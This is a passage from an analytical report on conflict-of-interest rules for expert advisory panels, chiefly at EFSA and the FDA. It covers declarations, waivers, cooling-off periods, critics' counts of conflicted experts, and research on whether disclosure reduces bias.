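The limit also applies to the share of a scientist's research funding that comes from industry, not the amount. A professor with €1 million for relevant research may take €250,000 of it from companies, while a colleague with €40,000 would exceed the limit if she took €12,000. There is a case for this, because the professor could lose her industry money and keep most of her laboratory, though €250,000 is still a lot to lose.

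Money from industry associations counts as private. Company contributions to publicly funded projects, such as those in the EU's research programmes, do not count, even when the companies pay a large part of the cost.

### How EFSA matches a declaration to a panel

Staff in the relevant EFSA unit compare each declaration with the group's mandate, then the legal department confirms or corrects their assessment. An expert may be eligible for one working group but not another.

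An expert who passes this check may still be excluded from some discussions. Suppose a microbiologist consults for a packaging company on a subject outside her panel's mandate. She can join the panel, and even chair it, but she must stay out of any agenda item that overlaps with the consultancy. At the start of each meeting, members announce any relevant interest they haven't yet declared. Staff immediately decide whether it excludes them from an item, and the minutes record the decision.

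EFSA's experts may not review their own work. If a panel is assessing fifty studies and a member wrote one of them, she must sit out the discussion of that study. If her study is the main subject of the task, she can't join the group at all. The rule for patents is similar. A plant scientist with a patent on one of many techniques before the panel on genetically modified organisms could be an ordinary member but not the chair, and she would have to sit out the discussion of her technique. A patent on the main subject of the task would exclude her, even if it had expired four years earlier.

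### Hearing experts and waivers

EFSA can still invite an excluded scientist as a hearing expert. She may present information and answer the group's questions, but may not help draft the assessment, join the group's discussion of it, vote, chair the meeting or act as rapporteur (the member who leads the work on an assessment). This allows a company's toxicologist to explain an odd result in the company's data without helping the group decide how to interpret it.

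Hearing experts must submit a declaration of interests, which EFSA publishes but does not screen. Inf'OGM, a French news organisation that covers genetically modified crops, regards this as a major blind spot. Hearing experts can't take part in the decision, so the risk seems to be that they influence the people who do.

EFSA can also grant waivers, but never to panel members. It can grant them only for working groups, which usually write the first draft of an assessment, and for the meetings at which national experts review pesticide assessments. The Executive Director must conclude that the expert's knowledge is essential, that EFSA could find no suitable alternative, and that inviting the person as a hearing expert would not be enough. Current industry employees and investors can't receive a waiver. An expert with a waiver can join discussions and help draft but can't be chair, vice-chair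 or rapporteur.

The FDA, by contrast, can give a voting panel member a waiver. EFSA's approach protects the vote better than it protects the draft. That may be the wrong priority if panels adopt most drafts without large changes, because the people who write a draft choose which studies to emphasise.

Waivers amounted to about 0.2 percent of the declarations that EFSA screened in 2022, according to *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023), a review that EFSA commissioned from the consultancy Economisti Associati. Inf'OGM reports that EFSA granted waivers for more than half of the conflicts it identified between 2018 and 2022. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of all declarations, most of which contain no conflict under EFSA's rules.

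National experts at the pesticide meetings also get a general exception. If they now work for a public institution, their past industry ties don't exclude them unless, in the previous two years, they worked for or advised the applicant company.

### Penalties for leaving something out

If an expert omits an interest that would have created a conflict, EFSA can reprimand them, suspend them for six months to a year, or dismiss them, with or without a ban of one to ten years on further work for the agency. The penalty depends on whether the omission was deliberate, how much money was involved, and what role the expert had in the group. EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year and may ask for an expert's tax return.

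After an expert is suspended or dismissed, EFSA must also review the assessments the expert contributed to and say how far that person influenced them. The requirement is sensible but hard to meet when a group has reached its conclusions through months of discussion.

### The International Life Sciences Institute

EFSA didn't have most of these rules in its first decade. Complaints about its experts increased around 2010, and many concerned the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a scientific organisation financed by food, chemical, pesticide, biotechnology and drug companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, names Coca-Cola, Heinz and Kraft among ILSI's founders in its report *Unhappy meal* (2013). Critics call ILSI a lobby group, but its European branch describes itself as an open forum in which scientists from universities,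 government and elsewhere produce peer-reviewed research.

The best-known case involved Diána Bánáti, a Hungarian scientist who had chaired EFSA's management board since 2008. She also sat on the board of ILSI Europe, and critics objected to this from September 2010, according to the campaign group Testbiotech's *Chair of Management Board at EFSA quits because of conflict of interests* (2012). She gave up the ILSI position the next month, as GMWatch's *EFSA chief resigns industry position* (2010) reports, and EFSA's board re-elected her as chair a year later.

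In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's board decided to return to ILSI Europe, this time to run it. EFSA (2012) announced on 9 May that she had resigned from the board the day before, at EFSA's request. It considered the two posts "incompatible". Nina Holland, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *EFSA Chair Moves to Food Industry Lobby Group* (2012), found it totally unacceptable that the head of a regulator's board could go straight to a lobbying job.

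EFSA did act on the conflict, and Bánáti had not been assessing products, so her case offers little evidence on whether ILSI influenced any scientific opinion. It does show that rules for panel members can't address conflicts involving board members. The 2025 decision addresses these only partly. For two years after leaving, former board members must tell EFSA about jobs that overlap with its work, but the decision gives EFSA no power to stop them from taking those jobs.

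ILSI also had links to the scientists who did assess products. In 2013, Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than 30 panel members with past ties to the institute. After Bánáti's resignation, EFSA told its experts to give up any ILSI positions to keep working for it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) confirms that the experts' declarations generally show these ties ending in mid-2012, so the critics largely got what they wanted on this point.

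### The auditors and the European Parliament

EFSA had begun to tighten its rules before Bánáti resigned. In December 2011, its board replaced a 2007 policy on declarations with a new policy on independence. The detailed rules applied from 21 February 2012 to the selection of members for eight panels and for the Scientific Committee, which develops methods that all the panels use (EFSA, 2012). They applied to everyone else from July. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that EFSA turned away 85 experts as a result. But the new rules had no cooling-off period, so an expert could leave an industry post and join a panel directly.

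The European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, to examine how agencies dealt with conflicts of interest. The Parliament's *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU Agencies* (2012) traces the request to press reports of alleged conflicts. In October 2012, the auditors reported that none of the four agencies they examined managed conflicts adequately (FoodNavigator, *Best of a bad bunch*, 2012), but that EFSA and the European Medicines Agency had the most advanced policies.

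The auditors thought all four agencies needed to do more to screen candidates before appointing them. EFSA replied that it already followed many of the recommendations and would examine the others, including a policy on gifts and invitations, according to EUbusiness' *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court* (2012).

Parliament's main means of pressure was the budget discharge, its yearly vote on whether to approve how an agency has spent its money. On 10 May 2012, a day after the news about Bánáti, it postponed the discharge for EFSA and two other agencies, as Agence Europe's *Conflicts of interest* (2012) reports. By 2017 it had used four discharge decisions in a row to ask EFSA to exclude experts from all its panels for two years after any material tie to a company whose products EFSA assesses, or to an organisation funded by such a company.

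### The 2013 count: 122 experts out of 209

Corporate Europe Observatory tested the 2011 policy by screening EFSA's experts itself. It downloaded their published declarations on 29 April 2013 and judged 849 interests one by one. It ignored undeclared ties, even any it came across. In its assessment, 122 of the 209 experts (58 percent) had at least one conflict with the commercial sector, for a total of 460 conflicts. The nutrition panel had the highest figure, with conflicts for 17 of its 20 members.

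EFSA (2013) replied within days that the group had assumed experts should have no contact with industry in any area of the agency's work, and that EFSA had "a different approach". It stressed that nobody employed by industry, or working full-time as a consultant, could sit on a panel. Sue Davies, chair of EFSA's management board, called the policy robust and noted that critics could do this kind of research only because EFSA published the declarations (Davies, 2013).

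These replies address the main count but not Corporate Europe Observatory's smaller, more serious claim that seven panel chairs and three vice-chairs should have failed under EFSA's own rules. A disagreement about how broad the rules should be can't explain those ten cases. EFSA and Davies both answered that the agency had applied its rules correctly, but neither discussed any of the ten.

The count also doesn't show that industry ties changed EFSA's advice. Chemistry World's *European Food Safety Agency rebuffs accusations of loopholes in rules governing conflicts* reports that Martin Pigeon, a co-author of the report, could not name an assessment that a conflicted expert had influenced. He conceded that its remark about EFSA's credibility was "nothing more than a doubt", and said that checking the science would have taken a colossal amount of work from people who weren't toxicologists.

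EFSA argues that no single expert can unduly influence a panel, because its members decide together and have an equal say. This is a good answer when one member has an industry tie, but it is less convincing when more than half do.

### The 2017 policy and the second count

In June 2017, as EFSA's board prepared to vote on a new policy, Corporate Europe Observatory published a second count. It covered 211 experts and used declarations from December 2015. This time it divided the conflicts into two types:

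- A direct conflict meant that a regulated company had given money to the expert or the expert's research team in the past five years, through a consultancy, research funding or shares.
- An indirect conflict meant that the expert had held a position in an organisation that got more than 20 percent of its funding from regulated companies.

It found direct conflicts for 26.5 percent of the experts and indirect ones for 30.3 percent. The group first stated that more than 16 percent had both, then corrected this to 10.9 percent. The corrected figure is consistent with the group's total of about 46 percent of experts with at least one conflict, since 26.5 plus 30.3 minus 10.9 is 45.9.

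Corporate Europe Observatory called this only slightly better than in 2013. That seems a little grudging, since the share had fallen by about a fifth. However, the group had simplified its method and thought that experts might have begun to disclose less. Its evidence on reappointments is more awkward for EFSA. About half of the experts had served on the previous panels, and they were as likely to have had a conflict in 2013 as the previous members overall. EFSA seems to have given these ties little weight when it decided whom to keep, as one would expect if it didn't regard them as conflicts.

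The new policy, which the board adopted on 21 June 2017, introduced a two-year cooling-off period for employment, consultancies, management roles and scientific advice. An earlier draft had left out research funding, and Parliament objected. The final version included research funding above the 25 percent limit.

EFSA's press release overstated the change. It promised to bar experts who had recently worked for organisations active in "areas covered by EFSA's remit", which would have met Parliament's main demand. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) pointed out that the policy itself applied the cooling-off period only to matters within "the mandate of the relevant EFSA scientific group". The 2023 evaluation confirms this reading, as EFSA later judged most interests against the group's mandate.

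The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament objected that someone paid by the agri-food industry could still evaluate a pesticide, provided the pesticide industry wasn't paying them directly. Corporate Europe Observatory welcomed the ban on consultancies, but thought the 25 percent limit was so high that it would exclude hardly anyone. It also feared that an expert could take 20 percent from each of several companies. EFSA's current calculation prevents this by adding all private money together.

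### One researcher, judged both ways

In its 2013 reply, EFSA gave the example of a member of its animal health and welfare panel who does company-funded research on human nutrition. Such a member could work at a public university, and the company could sell foods that EFSA assesses.

EFSA compares an expert's research with her panel's task. If she is a candidate for the animal welfare panel, funding for her research on human nutrition, however large, doesn't count because the subject falls outside the panel's task. She can join the panel, chair it and take part in every discussion.

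Corporate Europe Observatory checks the expert's funder against all of EFSA's work. EFSA reviews the company's products, and the company has paid for her research within the past five years. By this measure, she has a direct financial conflict and belongs in the 46 percent.

The table shows what EFSA would decide under its current rules if her circumstances were slightly different. Corporate Europe Observatory would count her as having a conflict of interest in every row.

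| Her tie to the food company | Panel | EFSA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| It funds her nutrition research | Animal welfare | She may serve |
| It provides 20% of her nutrition research money | Nutrition | She may serve |
| It provides 30% of her nutrition research money | Nutrition | Barred until two years after the funding ends |
| It provided 30%, but stopped three years ago | Nutrition | She may serve |
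| She advises it on nutrition, for 10% of her income | Animal welfare | She may serve, but misses any item that overlaps |
| She advises it on nutrition, for 30% of her income | Animal welfare | Barred, as an industry employee |

EFSA and its critics therefore differ on more than the breadth of the comparison. EFSA accepts research funding up to a limit, while the critics count direct payments of any size. EFSA generally stops counting a tie after two years, and the critics after five. In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory thought the breadth of the comparison was probably the main reason for its high figure, but the other two differences must add to it.

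EFSA defends its approach as proportionate. A company that pays for nutrition research has no obvious stake in an opinion on how farmers should house pigs, and excluding a researcher it funds would deprive the panel of a specialist. Critics answer that companies gain influence by building long relationships with scientists, and rarely by buying a particular opinion. In their view, these scientists gradually come to see problems as the industry does and bring that outlook to panels on unrelated subjects.

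The critics' argument is strongest for the Scientific Committee, because its methods affect every kind of product, which makes it hard to call any food company's interests irrelevant to its work. In 2017 Corporate Europe Observatory drew attention to a toxicologist whom EFSA had reappointed to the committee. He had been on ILSI's board of directors until April 2012, and ILSI also works on risk assessment methods.

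The argument is weaker for the animal welfare researcher. At the FDA, Pham-Kanter found bias mainly among members tied only to the company whose drug was under review. If EFSA's experts behave the same way, a method that treats money from any regulated company as equally serious will count many harmless ties.

But the same finding is a problem for EFSA, because its research funding test depends on the subject of the research, not on who pays for it. If the company also made an animal feed that the researcher's panel had to review, her nutrition grant still wouldn't count, because it pays for research in another field. The FDA's financial rules could produce the same result, but the FDA would then check separately for the appearance of a conflict. EFSA's definition of a conflict includes reasonable perception, but its table already classes research funding from outside the group's field as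 acceptable.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

The 2023 evaluation was broadly favourable. Economisti Associati held 37 interviews and received 256 survey responses, many from people who work with or for EFSA. It concluded that the 2017 policy had improved the agency's reputation among the organisations that deal with it, though public trust in the EU's food safety system had not risen.

The consultants advised against Parliament's demand to judge every interest against EFSA's whole remit, because they thought it would severely reduce the supply of experts. The prospect of stricter rules often worried EFSA's staff and experts, while outside organisations were more open to it.

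EFSA kept the main features of its system in the 2024 policy. The wording that limits the cooling-off period to matters within a group's mandate is unchanged from 2017, as is the 25 percent limit. The consultants had suggested letting hearing experts with no industry job or investments contribute in writing and join discussions, but EFSA kept the existing restrictions.

EFSA's management board used to handle its own members' conflicts of interest. Now the Executive Director assesses their declarations, with advice from an ethics adviser, and can exclude a member from a discussion or vote. This is an improvement on self-policing, but the board appoints the Executive Director, who may hesitate to exclude one of its members.

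The consultants also recommended that EFSA mention national interests and political pressure more explicitly. Some people they consulted saw a growing risk as EFSA passed more of its scientific work to organisations chosen by national governments. Staff at a national institute with no industry funding may still know which answer their government would prefer. The 2024 policy doesn't mention either risk by name, and under EFSA's public-interest exception, working for such an institute is not normally a conflict. The Executive Director must review the detailed rules by 1 December 2027.

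## Are declarations of interest complete, and does publishing them help?

Most of the rules described so far depend on what experts declare. The FDA can't recuse a member over shares it doesn't know about, and EFSA can't apply its 25 percent limit to a grant the expert left out. The agencies differ in how thoroughly they check for omissions and in how much of each declaration the public can see.

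### What the agencies check and publish

FDA staff rely on what members disclose, do little checking, and keep the forms confidential. GAO explains that a government-wide ethics regulation requires agencies to withhold financial disclosure reports, while a separate regulation requires them to release waivers. The public therefore sees a member's finances only when the FDA finds a disqualifying interest and waives it, and can't distinguish a member with no ties from one who left a tie off the form.

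The same regulation applies to the EPA, so its panel members' financial reports are confidential too. As Judge Cote described in the grant-holder case, EPA ethics officials check the forms against federal law. This check can show whether the law allows a declared interest, but not whether the member declared everything. The public minutes record recusals, so outsiders can learn that a member sat out a discussion, but they can't see the member's financial report.

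EFSA publishes every declaration on its website. In a 2024 factsheet, EFSA said that it checks a sample of declarations each year for compliance and accuracy, and its 2025 rules raised this to twice a year. Checking a sample will miss most omissions, but experts who know that EFSA might ask for their tax return have a reason to fill in their declarations carefully.

The FDA has some reason to call other sources unreliable or not directly relevant. The most obvious one, Open Payments, is a federal database in which drug and device companies report what they pay clinicians, so it would miss a statistician's consulting fees or a patient advocate's unpaid seat on a charity's board. But staff could use the database without treating it as proof. If it showed a $40,000 payment from the sponsor that a doctor hadn't listed, they could ask her about it.

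It is hard to tell how often members omit interests from their declarations. Outsiders can't check FDA or EPA members' forms against payment records, because they can't see the forms. They could check the declarations of EFSA's experts, but Corporate Europe Observatory deliberately excluded undeclared ties from its 2013 count. Researchers in the United States have instead compared members' ties with those the FDA announced at its meetings. This shows which ties the public wasn't told about, but the FDA may have known about them.

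Even honest members may not know how much to report to the FDA. According to GAO, members use the FDA's form to list jobs, consultancies, contracts and grants that are current or under negotiation, and any speaking, writing or expert-witness work from the past 12 months. The form sets no period for other past relationships, so members must decide how far back to go. EFSA asks its members to declare interests from the past five years.

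### Patient and consumer representatives

FDA drug panels usually include a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and a patient representative, who speaks for patients and their caregivers. Both can vote, and both declare their interests on the same form as the scientists. They rarely have direct financial ties to drug companies, but many help run advocacy groups that do.

Kanter and Mankowitz looked for ties between drug companies and the patient and consumer representatives at 234 FDA meetings held between 2013 and 2022. They took the names of 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives from rosters and transcripts, searched online for groups in which each person was active in the year of the meeting, and checked whether the groups' donors included drug companies. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company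 funding. At 10.7 percent, or about 25 meetings, the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

The true figures are probably higher, because when the researchers couldn't identify a group's donors for a given year, they assumed that none were drug companies. But they also counted unpaid roles, and some of these ties may have mattered little to the people who had them.

Consumer representatives with ties to industry-funded groups attended 89 percent of the meetings on nervous system drugs, but that could reflect one or two people. Across all the panels, 39 consumer representatives covered 224 meetings, nearly six each, so one person can raise a panel's figure for years. In a university news release quoted by HealthDay (2026), Kanter said it is reasonable to ask whether groups' dependence on industry affects how patient representatives vote, but the study didn't test this.

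The FDA may have known about many of the ties to sponsors. Its 2016 draft guidance treats an active role in a group that the sponsor funds as an appearance issue rather than a financial conflict, presumably because approving a drug has no direct and predictable effect on the sponsor's next donation to the group. Members must report such roles, and the FDA can authorise them to take part without telling the public.

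But some representatives may never have reported their roles. The form covers appearance issues in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. The instructions for that section mention gifts of research materials and studies initiated by researchers, but not advocacy groups. A volunteer on a charity's board could read that section and honestly conclude that she had nothing to declare.

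Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to rewrite that part of the form and publish its appearance authorizations. A better form alone would help the FDA's staff but not the public. Announcing a member's role in a group wouldn't be enough either, because the FDA has no way of telling the public who funds the group.

### Speakers at the meetings

People who address a panel without belonging to it face looser rules. The FDA requires the guest speakers it invites to file a disclosure form, but only encourages members of the public to mention their interests. GAO counted disclosures by both at the 17 opioid meetings:

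- Fifteen of the 22 guest speakers made a statement about their financial interests. Some had consulted for drug companies. The other seven may have had nothing to acknowledge.
- Members of the public gave 137 presentations and made a statement in 109 of them. Most said they had no relevant interests. In the other 28 presentations, about one in five, the panel heard nothing either way.

Conflicts were more common in a larger study by Leah Rand and colleagues (2025). *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mass General Brigham, reports that they reviewed 1,481 testimonies by 1,217 people at 161 drug-panel meetings between 2015 and 2023. Speakers disclosed a conflict in 43 percent of the testimonies, usually because a drug company had given money to them or their organisation. Overall, 82 percent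 supported approval, and speakers with a conflict were 11 percent more likely to support it than those who reported none. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* found a stronger association in earlier studies, where conflicted speakers had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying favourably.

The hearings favour approval partly because of money and partly because of who attends. Of the patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, often from a clinical trial, 99 percent supported it, whereas public health advocates withheld support in 72 percent of their testimonies. A patient whose pain went away may have more reason to travel to the meeting than one who dropped out of the trial. PharmaVoice cites another study, of panels on psychiatric drugs, in which travel and lodging made up more than a third of the conflicts that speakers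 reported. Paying patients' air fares can affect which of them the panel hears, even if it doesn't change their opinions of the drug.

Rand's team recommends that the FDA require speakers to disclose their interests and consider checking them, using Open Payments for clinicians and tax filings for organisations. This would fill gaps in the disclosures but would not make the speakers more representative. In June 2015 a panel supported Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women that the FDA had already rejected twice, and the FDA approved it that year. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that speakers at the hearing seem to have followed the FDA's advice on disclosure. People still worried that the speakers had improperly swayed the panel and the FDA.

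The FDA's new "expert panels", which it considers exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, raise a similar problem with the experts themselves. One panel urged the agency to remove a long-standing warning from hormone drugs for menopause. According to a 2025 news story carried by MarketBeat, most of the doctors at that meeting prescribed the hormones or were involved in an industry campaign against the warning. Nearly 80 researchers wrote to the FDA in protest and asked for a regular advisory committee meeting. The rules for regular committees don't disqualify doctors for prescribing a product, but the FDA would have had to review any payments from the campaign, and publish a waiver if they amounted to a disqualifying interest.

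### Payments that arrive after the vote

In July 2018 the journal Science published an investigation by the reporter Charles Piller into drug company payments to FDA advisers after they had served. Piller and his colleagues examined 107 advisers who had reviewed 28 drugs, according to Science & Enterprise (2018). Forty of them later received at least $10,000 from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that 26 advisers, almost a quarter of the total, received more than $100,000.

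The FDA's rules don't cover these payments, because there is usually nothing to declare at the time of the meeting. The criminal statute applies to a future employer only if the member is already negotiating with it or has arranged a job. BioSpace's *Investigation Examines Big Pharma Payments to FDA Advisers* reports the agency's explanation that members must declare a "prospective employer" but not payments they merely anticipate. An adviser may know that companies like to hire specialists who have supported their drugs, but she has nothing to declare unless a company has approached her.

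Cooling-off periods don't help with ties formed after panel service either, because they apply only to earlier ties. EFSA makes a company's former consultant wait before she joins a panel on the same subject, but it doesn't make her wait to consult for the company again after she leaves the panel.

The figures don't show whether the payments were rewards. Companies need specialists in the diseases their drugs treat, and the FDA picks its advisers from the same small group. Many advisers would probably have received industry money even if they had never sat on a panel. A better test would compare advisers who voted for a drug with those who voted against it, or with similar specialists who never advised the FDA. But even if no company intended a reward, an adviser who expects paid work from industry in future has a reason not to offend the companies that might offer it.

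The investigation also found payments that were easier to foresee. Many of the advisers had received money from the same companies while they were serving or in the year before. BioSpace reports that these payments appeared in scholarly publications but not in the FDA's disclosures. The advisers may still have listed them on their forms. The FDA may have judged a payment unrelated to the meeting, or authorised the member to take part without publishing the decision. Outsiders would need to see the form to know whether an adviser had left a payment out.

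Piller suggested that the FDA tighten its agreements with advisers about later work. A ban on taking money from the sponsor for two years after the vote would address the problem directly. But researchers would have to give up two years of possible funding for a short spell of public service, and many would probably refuse.

### Does disclosure correct bias?

Disclosure is supposed to help people discount biased advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University which suggested that it could do the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators, and the estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers had better information because they could examine each jar closely and knew that it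 held between $10 and $30.

Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while two groups earned more when the estimator guessed high. For one of those two groups, a line in large bold type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average. The results in the table come from the version of the study in Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

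| Advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Gap between advice and adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 too high |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 too high |

The conflict made the advice worse, and disclosing it more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators generally discounted the advice less than they should have.

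The experimenters also asked advisers for a private estimate and paid them for its accuracy. Advisers with a conflict still gave higher estimates than those without one, so some may have partly believed the inflated figures they gave to other people. If so, a promise to be honest wouldn't have removed the bias.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, got a similar result, then reversed it by changing one feature. They had 97 pairs of people play a game in which one person, the adviser, knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in and earned more if the other guessed too high. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 29 dots when their incentives were secret and by 92 when they had to disclose them.

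In a second experiment, new advisers could choose to be paid for their partners' accuracy instead. The share who accepted the conflict was 63 percent when nobody would see the choice, but only 33 percent when they had to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39 percent accepted the conflict when it was secret and 16 percent when they had to disclose it.

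Disclosure worked in these later experiments mainly by discouraging people from taking on conflicts. It could do the same on a panel. A cardiologist who hopes to advise a regulator might turn down a speaking fee if she knew that her colleagues and journalists would read about it. But she can't do much about her university's contracts or a consultancy that ended last year, so the first experiment is the closer comparison for those.

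Other researchers have found conditions under which disclosure reduces bias even when advisers can't avoid the conflict. Cain and Banker (2020) review three of these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure helped when advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when the audience could punish bad advice. Sah argued that it helps in medicine because doctors have a strong norm of putting patients first.

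Cain and Banker object that lies were too easy to recognise in these experiments. Advisers often knew that the right answer lay within a narrow range, so anyone who recommended a number outside it was plainly dishonest. Most doctors with conflicts of interest sincerely believe in what they recommend, and when the evidence is unclear nobody can show that they are biased. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection applies well to advisory panels. When a member thinks a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, others at the meeting can rarely prove that member wrong.

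In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used jars of coins, but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They also report that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Panel members have reputations, but they don't compete for the regulator's business at each meeting.

In all these experiments, the person receiving the advice had barely seen the jar or the grid, whereas the FDA's own scientists have usually studied a drug's data for months before a panel meets and are much better placed to notice an exaggeration. The advisers in the experiments also worked alone, while a panel has a dozen or so members who can challenge one another. The experiments are more relevant to members of the public, who have neither the data nor the training to decide how much to discount a consultant's opinion.

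These results are also a reason not to use disclosure in place of recusal. If a chair announces that a member consults for the drug's sponsor but lets her take part as usual, she may feel freer to argue for the drug, and her colleagues may hesitate to treat her with suspicion. Cain and Banker note that in other experiments, some people felt pressured to follow advice from someone with a conflict of interest because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation.

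### What outsiders can check

A better argument for publishing declarations is that outsiders can check whether an expert has left something out and whether the agency has followed its own rules. This doesn't depend on readers correcting for bias. CSPI had to search medical journals to find the ties of advisers on the FDA's painkiller panel, while Corporate Europe Observatory could download EFSA's declarations and name the panel chairs it thought should have failed. EFSA disagreed, but both sides were arguing about the same documents.

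A declaration is more useful if readers also know what the expert said. This was the issue in *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in July 2015. EFSA had written guidance on which published studies companies must submit when they apply for approval of a pesticide. Two campaign groups, the environmental lawyers ClientEarth and the Pesticide Action Network, asked for the documents behind it. EFSA released the outside experts' comments but removed the names showing who had made each one. The experts' names and declarations were already public, but the groups couldn't connect any expert to any comment.

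EFSA argued that information showing which expert had contributed what was personal data, and a lower court agreed that EFSA could withhold it. The Court of Justice accepted that the information was personal data but overturned the lower court's ruling. Under EU law, the groups requesting the information had to show that they needed it. They pointed to a study that found links between industry and most members of an EFSA working group. The judges thought this was enough, because nobody could check whether a particular expert had been impartial without knowing what that expert had contributed. EFSA claimed that naming the experts could harm their privacy and integrity, but it offered no evidence of a risk to these particular people.

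The judges treated suspicion of industry influence as a reason for more openness, even though the experts' declarations were already online. But the ruling didn't require EFSA to name the expert behind every future comment. Anyone who wants the names may still have to ask and explain why, and an agency with real evidence that an expert would be harassed could be allowed to withhold them.

FDA panels, by contrast, meet in public, and anyone can read in the transcripts what a member said about a drug, but members' disclosure forms are confidential. A reader may have to search medical journals, as CSPI did in 2005, to learn whether a member used to consult for the drug's sponsor.

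## Does excluding conflicted experts cost a panel its expertise?

The best argument for waivers is that recusal, unlike disclosure, takes people off a panel, and some of them may know things that no other member does. A company developing a drug for an uncommon disease needs the few doctors who treat it, because they have the patients for its trials and know how the disease usually progresses. The FDA wants the same doctors when it later seeks advice on the drug. If the agency excludes them all, it must either delay the meeting while staff look for others or hold it with people who know the disease less well and may miss a flaw in the trial.

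McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call this the "shared pool" dilemma. The 92 FDA panel members in their study generally saw the process as impartial but acknowledged that it was hard to recruit qualified scientists with no stake in the outcome.

The FDA also has little time to replace excluded members. *FDA Advisory Committees: An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest* (Golec, Cooper and Choi, 2013) reports that the agency schedules a meeting about two months ahead and posts waivers two to three weeks before it. In the month or so between, staff must contact members, check their forms, exclude some and find replacements.

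Opponents of waivers reply that agencies rarely search hard for experts without conflicts. GAO found some support for this in 2008. FDA officials generally considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit, but it could produce only a limited number of nominations. The Gray Sheet's *Advisory panel conflicts* reports that GAO thought the agency could have reached out more to retired experts and academics, but the FDA disputed this criticism. The FDA staff and former panel members GAO interviewed agreed, however, that the agency and industry wanted the same leading experts.

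Opponents also point out that a panel can hear a conflicted expert without giving her a vote. How much expertise this preserves depends on what else she may do. If she joins the whole discussion, the panel keeps her knowledge along with any bias. If she only presents and answers questions, like a hearing expert at EFSA, she can't correct a misunderstanding that comes up later.

Several countries do not use waivers. In a comparison of nine drug-review systems, Golec and colleagues list the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand as allowing waivers, and the United Kingdom, the European Union, China, Japan and India as barring conflicted members. The British, Chinese and Japanese committees can also get evaluations from experts whose names are kept secret. This lets a committee use specialists' knowledge without giving them a vote, but outsiders can't check anonymous experts for conflicts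 of interest.

### Seventy possible substitutes

The FDA paid Eastern Research Group, the consulting firm that later studied its advisers' votes, to find out whether members with conflict-of-interest waivers were more expert than others and whether the agency could replace them. The resulting report, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), covers 124 standing members, who serve fixed terms, at 16 meetings between December 2005 and October 2006. Thirty-two of them had waivers.

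The team measured expertise by years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications, and h-index (a scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers that other work has cited at least 20 times each). It put each measure on a scale from 0 for the lowest member to 1 for the highest:

(member's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Each member's expertise index was the average of the four. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.003). A member would need about 260 more publications to raise her index by that much if nothing else changed.

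Long careers and many papers raise an expert's score on the index, but they don't guarantee knowledge of the drug. A famous cardiologist could score far above a younger colleague who has spent ten years studying the heart rhythm disorder that the drug treats. The study also left out temporary members, whom the FDA often invites to a single meeting because they know the topic. At the sampled meetings, 12 percent of temporary voting members' places needed a waiver, compared with 29 percent of standing members' places. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team picked only meetings where a standing member had a waiver. Still, it suggests that the FDA can often find a specialist without a conflict for a single meeting.

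The size of a member's conflict had no clear relationship with expertise. The median waiver covered interests worth $14,500, and only 17 percent of waivers exceeded $50,000. A $50,000 ceiling would therefore have left most of these members eligible, and there is no evidence in the study that it would have excluded the most expert ones.

The team looked for substitutes for the 17 members who had waivers at the four meetings with the most waivers. It searched publication databases and medical schools' websites and found 70 candidates. Their average index was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the members with waivers, though the candidates' scores left out clinical experience. The search took about 88 hours, or roughly five for each member to be replaced. FDA staff then looked through the candidates' published articles for statements about financial ties.

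| Field | Members with waivers | Candidates | Candidates who stated they had no conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Oncology or haematology | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Pharmacology | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Biostatistics | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Oncology nursing | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Health literacy | 1 | 6 | 2 |
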